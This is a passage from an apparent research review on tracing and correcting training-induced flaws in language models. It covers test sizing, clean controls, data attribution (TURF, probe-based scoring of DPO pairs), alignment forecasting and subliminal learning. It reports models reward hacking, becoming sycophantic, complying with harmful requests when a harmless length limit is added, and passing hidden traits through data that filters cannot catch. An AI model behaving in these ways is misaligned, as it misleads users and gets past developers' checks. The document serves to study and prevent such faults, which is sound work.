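The test also needs enough answers to detect rare behaviour. If a prompt produces bad behaviour 0.41% of the time, a developer needs about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 100 answers show no bad behaviour, the true rate could still be almost 3%.

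Some of the tests of a repaired model should be ones that were not used to make the repair. Chen and colleagues found that when their agents worked to improve only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best score will also get a fairer estimate from a new test, because the best score is partly luck.

Capability checks can reveal damage that a safety test would miss. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model on a random mixture of safety data, using settings that had worked well for Qwen, and its score on a difficult knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, they had to use so much ordinary training data that only 15% of the training budget was left for the repair, and sycophancy barely fell. They conclude that developers should mix such corrections into general post-training instead of adding them to a finished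 model.

Retraining can also overcorrect a model. A model trained to resist mistaken users might refuse to admit its own mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues included conversations in which the user was right. A test for goblin mentions should likewise include requests for fantasy stories, where a goblin may be appropriate.

Measurements of a model's internal activity may reveal changes that its answers don't show. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that tends to be active on text by morally questionable characters. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in their test. After a repair, a developer could check whether such a feature has returned to its earlier level. A return to that level would only be supporting evidence, because any leftover behaviour might depend on a different feature.

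The best control for a repaired model is one that had the same training without the flaw. Jose and Stastny built such a control for their reward-hacking experiment by training another model in the environment with every loophole closed. Suppose a repaired model mentions goblins in two answers per thousand. If the control does the same, those mentions are probably legitimate. If the control mentions them in only one answer per ten thousand, the repair has not fully removed the flaw's effect. A checkpoint from before the flaw is a weaker control because it also lacks everything useful the model learned later.

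A developer who had trained a full clean control for a commercial model could release the control and discard the repaired model. A practical substitute is to train two smaller models, one on a clean reward and one on the flawed reward, then repair the second and measure whether the repair closes the gap between them.

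## Studies that trace a behaviour to its training data

A developer who wants to train a clean control, or restart a run without repeating the mistake, has to know what to leave out. The search often begins with a correlation, such as OpenAI's finding that answers with creature words scored higher under the Nerdy reward. But something else may explain both the behaviour and the feature of the training it correlates with.

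*Attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Many methods measure how closely an example resembles the behaviour, so they can wrongly select examples that had little effect on it. To confirm the cause, the developer needs a *controlled rerun*, which repeats the training from the same starting weights and changes only the suspected data or reward. OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is a rare example of this for a commercial model.

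Removing any data changes a model somewhat, so it helps to do another rerun that removes the same amount of data at random. Even then, a rerun can miss a cause if two datasets teach the same habit, because removing one of them may make little difference.

### Habits from a few hundred examples

Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach something specific. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show that models also learn accidental patterns in these datasets. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that the equation was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

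Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so Murray and colleagues did their tracing on Tülu 3, whose 940,000 or so SFT examples are public. Their attribution tool, TURF, works in four steps:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. Software sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups of similar ones.
2. Given a bad answer, one model describes it without being told what is wrong with it. A second model picks the descriptions that best account for the fault.
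3. For each of these, software finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts which groups of prompt descriptions appear alongside them.
4. The feature of the original prompt with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code nobody had asked for when a prompt used formal language. TURF's count for "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" was 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

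That is still a correlation, but Murray and colleagues tested two other behaviours by retraining models. Tülu 3 tended to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase found in more than 100,000 training examples. Models trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source.

The other habit came from about 250 examples that correct a false assumption in a question, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. After training on them, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples and of added examples about real inventions. Removing the false-invention examples or adding real ones reduced the wrong denials. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the models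 kept the behaviour the examples were meant to teach.

The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 that teaches the model to push back against users. Leaving out the whole dataset lowered the general rate of wrong denials, so the 250 were not the only cause, and removing only these most obvious examples would have left part of the behaviour in place.

These reruns covered only SFT. To see what later training does, Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3's public checkpoints after SFT, preference tuning and RL. The habits they measured sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, but generally did not disappear, and the researchers found no way to predict the changes. Rerunning SFT alone can therefore show where a habit began, but not how common it will be in the released model. Model size mattered less, as the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all picked up the habits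 tested. This gives some support for testing a suspected cause on a small model first.

### Mislabelled preferences in Olmo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a more serious fault in Olmo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute. The seven-billion-parameter version refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It gave harmful answers to 7.63% of 120 such prompts. The rate was close to zero before preference tuning.

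The preference tuning used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. Twenty language models wrote the answers for the 378,341 pairs, and GPT-4o scored each answer. The highest-scoring answer became the accepted one. In some pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused it. The fault thus came partly from a flawed grader, so this study is more relevant to a flawed reward than most work on training data.

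Xiao and Aranguri's method compares patterns of activity inside the model as it was before DPO. They fed it a harmful answer and a refusal to the same prompt and subtracted the average activity for the refusal from that for the harmful answer. Averaging the results over 150 prompts gave a direction, *v*, that represents the fault. For each training pair, they subtracted the activity for the rejected answer from that for the accepted one to get *v_d*. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

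score = (v · v_d) / (|v| |v_d|)

Each pair's score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means that training on the pair should push the model towards the fault. Xiao and Aranguri then removed the highest-scoring pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the DPO data | Harmful answers, pairs chosen by score | Harmful answers, pairs chosen at random |
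|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 5.13% | 6.78% |
| Remove 12,000 pairs | 3.30% | 8.18% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Swap 3,000 pairs | 6.38% | 7.68% |
| Swap 12,000 pairs | 6.33% | 5.16% |
| Swap 30,000 pairs | 1.66% | 4.96% |

The removals are good evidence that the chosen pairs helped cause the fault, because removing random pairs had little effect. The swaps are harder to interpret. Swapping 30,000 chosen pairs gave the lowest rate in the table, but swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate by more than a third. At 12,000 pairs, random swaps gave a lower rate than chosen ones.

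Swapping also had side effects. With 30,000 chosen pairs swapped, the model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 68.2%, and refusals of safe requests rose from 6.8% to 11.2%. Random swaps did almost as much damage, so the likely cause is that many correct labels were reversed. Removing the same chosen pairs instead did not change the mathematics score beyond the margin of error, but it raised refusals to 9.2%.

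The lowest rate, 1.17%, came from dropping every pair that contained an answer by any of four source models, including GPT-4o. Xiao and Aranguri picked these four because a variant of their method ranked an unusually large share of the models' accepted answers among the 3,000 most suspect. Even for the most suspect of the four, though, only 1.4% of its accepted answers were in the top 3,000, compared with an average of 0.8%. The mathematics score did not fall. But the four models wrote the accepted answer in about a quarter of all pairs, so dropping them removed at least three times as much data as the largest cut in the table, and Xiao and Aranguri do not report a rerun that dropped four other models.

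Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, while having a language model rate them for toxicity cost $500. The language model's ranking worked better when the experimenters removed only 3,000 pairs, bringing the rate down to 3.48%.

Xiao and Aranguri found the fault without looking for it. They compared a random sample of training pairs with the changes that DPO had made to answers on real users' prompts, then grouped similar results and read through them. In other groups, the model was learning to use more bold text and to give longer answers to greetings. This kind of search could help a developer whose tests don't include the prompts that would reveal a fault, although a person still has to recognise which groups matter.

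The study covers one fault in one family of models, and the method has not been tested on RL. A developer could rerun RL without the flawed reward, but the model would then generate different rollouts. The rerun would therefore test the effect of the reward as a whole, not of particular examples.

### Predicting failures before training

Attribution traces a failure to training data after the failure has appeared. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues instead try to predict whether training on a dataset will cause a particular failure, such as sycophancy or deception. A developer could use such a forecast to check replacement data before paying for a second training run.

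To build a test, they fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 failures with multiple-choice questions. They counted a failure as having emerged only if its increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift caused by harmless training data. Their forecaster combines four numbers. Two are how often the failure emerged in other training runs and how often the model already chooses the bad answer. An AI agent reads the dataset to supply the other two, which are how coherently the data pushes a model towards the failure and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour.

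The forecaster scored 0.801 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, so given one case where a failure emerged and one where it didn't, it gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. The cases involved stronger models than those used to build it, and different datasets. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked for a forecast directly.

Some of that accuracy comes from knowing which failures are common. The first number alone scores 0.713, but it can't help choose between datasets because it is the same for all of them. With the failure held fixed, the full forecaster scores 0.792, so reading the data does help.

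Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's own filter for fine-tuning data. A model read each conversation with the forecast in view and removed 244. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the share of bad answers on the multiple-choice questions, in percentage points:

| Model | Nothing removed | 244 flagged conversations removed | 244 random conversations removed |
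|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering improved the result for all three models, but random deletion improved it more on GPT-4.1. A second round of filtering with a different forecaster gave the same ordering. Only the gain on Qwen3.5-4B is clearly larger than the half-point that Chen and colleagues consider too small to affect behaviour.

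The benefit of filtering is even less clear in conversation. Chen and colleagues used the Petri auditor to hold 1,500 conversations with each version of GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning its behaviour was from 1 to 10. Training on the unfiltered data raised the average rating by 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the filtered data, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In shorter conversations, the filtered version showed no advantage.

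The multiple-choice questions may predict poorly how a model behaves in a long conversation. UltraChat may also have contained too little harmful material for filtering to make a difference. When Chen and colleagues used data that was one-tenth sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another, though again only on multiple-choice questions. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, so they don't show whether anyone can predict the effects of training on a reward.

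### Why filtered data can still pass on a trait

A developer who filters a flawed model's answers before training a successor on them may still miss some, and a small number can be enough to change the successor's behaviour. In Tülu 3's training data, 220 examples about the model's identity, roughly one in 4,000, led it to claim that the Allen Institute had also made other companies' models.

The other problem is that a model can pick up a trait from training examples that contain no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it. A "teacher" model is told in its system prompt that it loves owls, for example, and then continues lists of random numbers.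 A filter discards anything that isn't a properly formatted list. A "student", which starts as the same model without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of the lists and is then asked to name its favourite animal. A control student trains on lists from a teacher that had no such prompt.

The effect can be very large. When the teacher was prompted to love Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect also varies erratically across traits and models. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that loved them, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect with any trait. For one animal, the panda, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so a filter of that kind could barely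 have told them apart.

The signal that carries a trait from teacher to student seems to lie in a few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that excluding those positions from training mostly stops the transfer. Cloud and colleagues originally reported that the teacher and student must share a base model, and the 2026 paper gives the same condition.

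Later experiments mostly support a weaker version of that condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals and found no transfer between Olmo and Qwen in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data, a million lists from a Qwen teacher that loved cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that the two models need not share their initial weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. In these number experiments, a shared base model therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Ordinary text may carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do, which matters because most SFT examples are text.

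Subliminal learning also appears to depend on how the student is trained and prompted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they updated all of the model's weights. The prompt mattered too. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt it had seen in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original 8.9%. If these results hold for larger models, developers who update all the weights have less reason to worry about subliminal learning. But a test without the training prompt could miss a trait that did transfer.

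Scores may also pass traits to a model. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small models picked up a trait from the scores a judge model gave their answers during RL. The effect was weaker when the judge came from a different model family.

In a root-cause correction, the teacher and student are often versions of the same base model. This is the case when a developer returns to a clean checkpoint and trains it on filtered answers from the flawed model, and also in Microsoft AI's self-distillation. Subliminal learning is strongest between models related in this way. The number experiments gave the teacher its trait through a prompt, so they don't show whether a habit learned from a reward, such as mentioning goblins, would pass on in the same way. A developer who has the resources can avoid this risk by having an unaffected model write new examples.

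### The records a correction needs

Xiao and Aranguri could run their tests because the Allen Institute had published Olmo 2's training data, its intermediate checkpoints and the name of the model that generated each answer. A company needs the same records to run such tests on its own models, and it has to keep them from the start because it may not be able to reconstruct them later.

| Record | What it lets the developer do |
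|---|---|
| Every version of each reward, with the steps at which it was in use | Find when the flaw entered and which later models it affected |
| The score of each rollout or answer, with the grader that gave it and what the grader could see | Find the examples that a faulty grader favoured |
| The dataset each example came from | Remove or rebalance one source and rerun the training |
| The model that wrote each example, and the prompt it had | Replace a flawed model's examples, including those with no visible fault |
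| Checkpoints from before the fault, with the training settings | Start a rerun or the corrected training from clean weights |

The record of who wrote each training example has to cover more than one generation of models. Suppose a flawed model writes examples for a second model, which then writes examples for a third. Searching the third model's data for the flawed model's name would find nothing, even though the third model could have picked up the habit through the second. The developer would also need to know what the second model was trained on.
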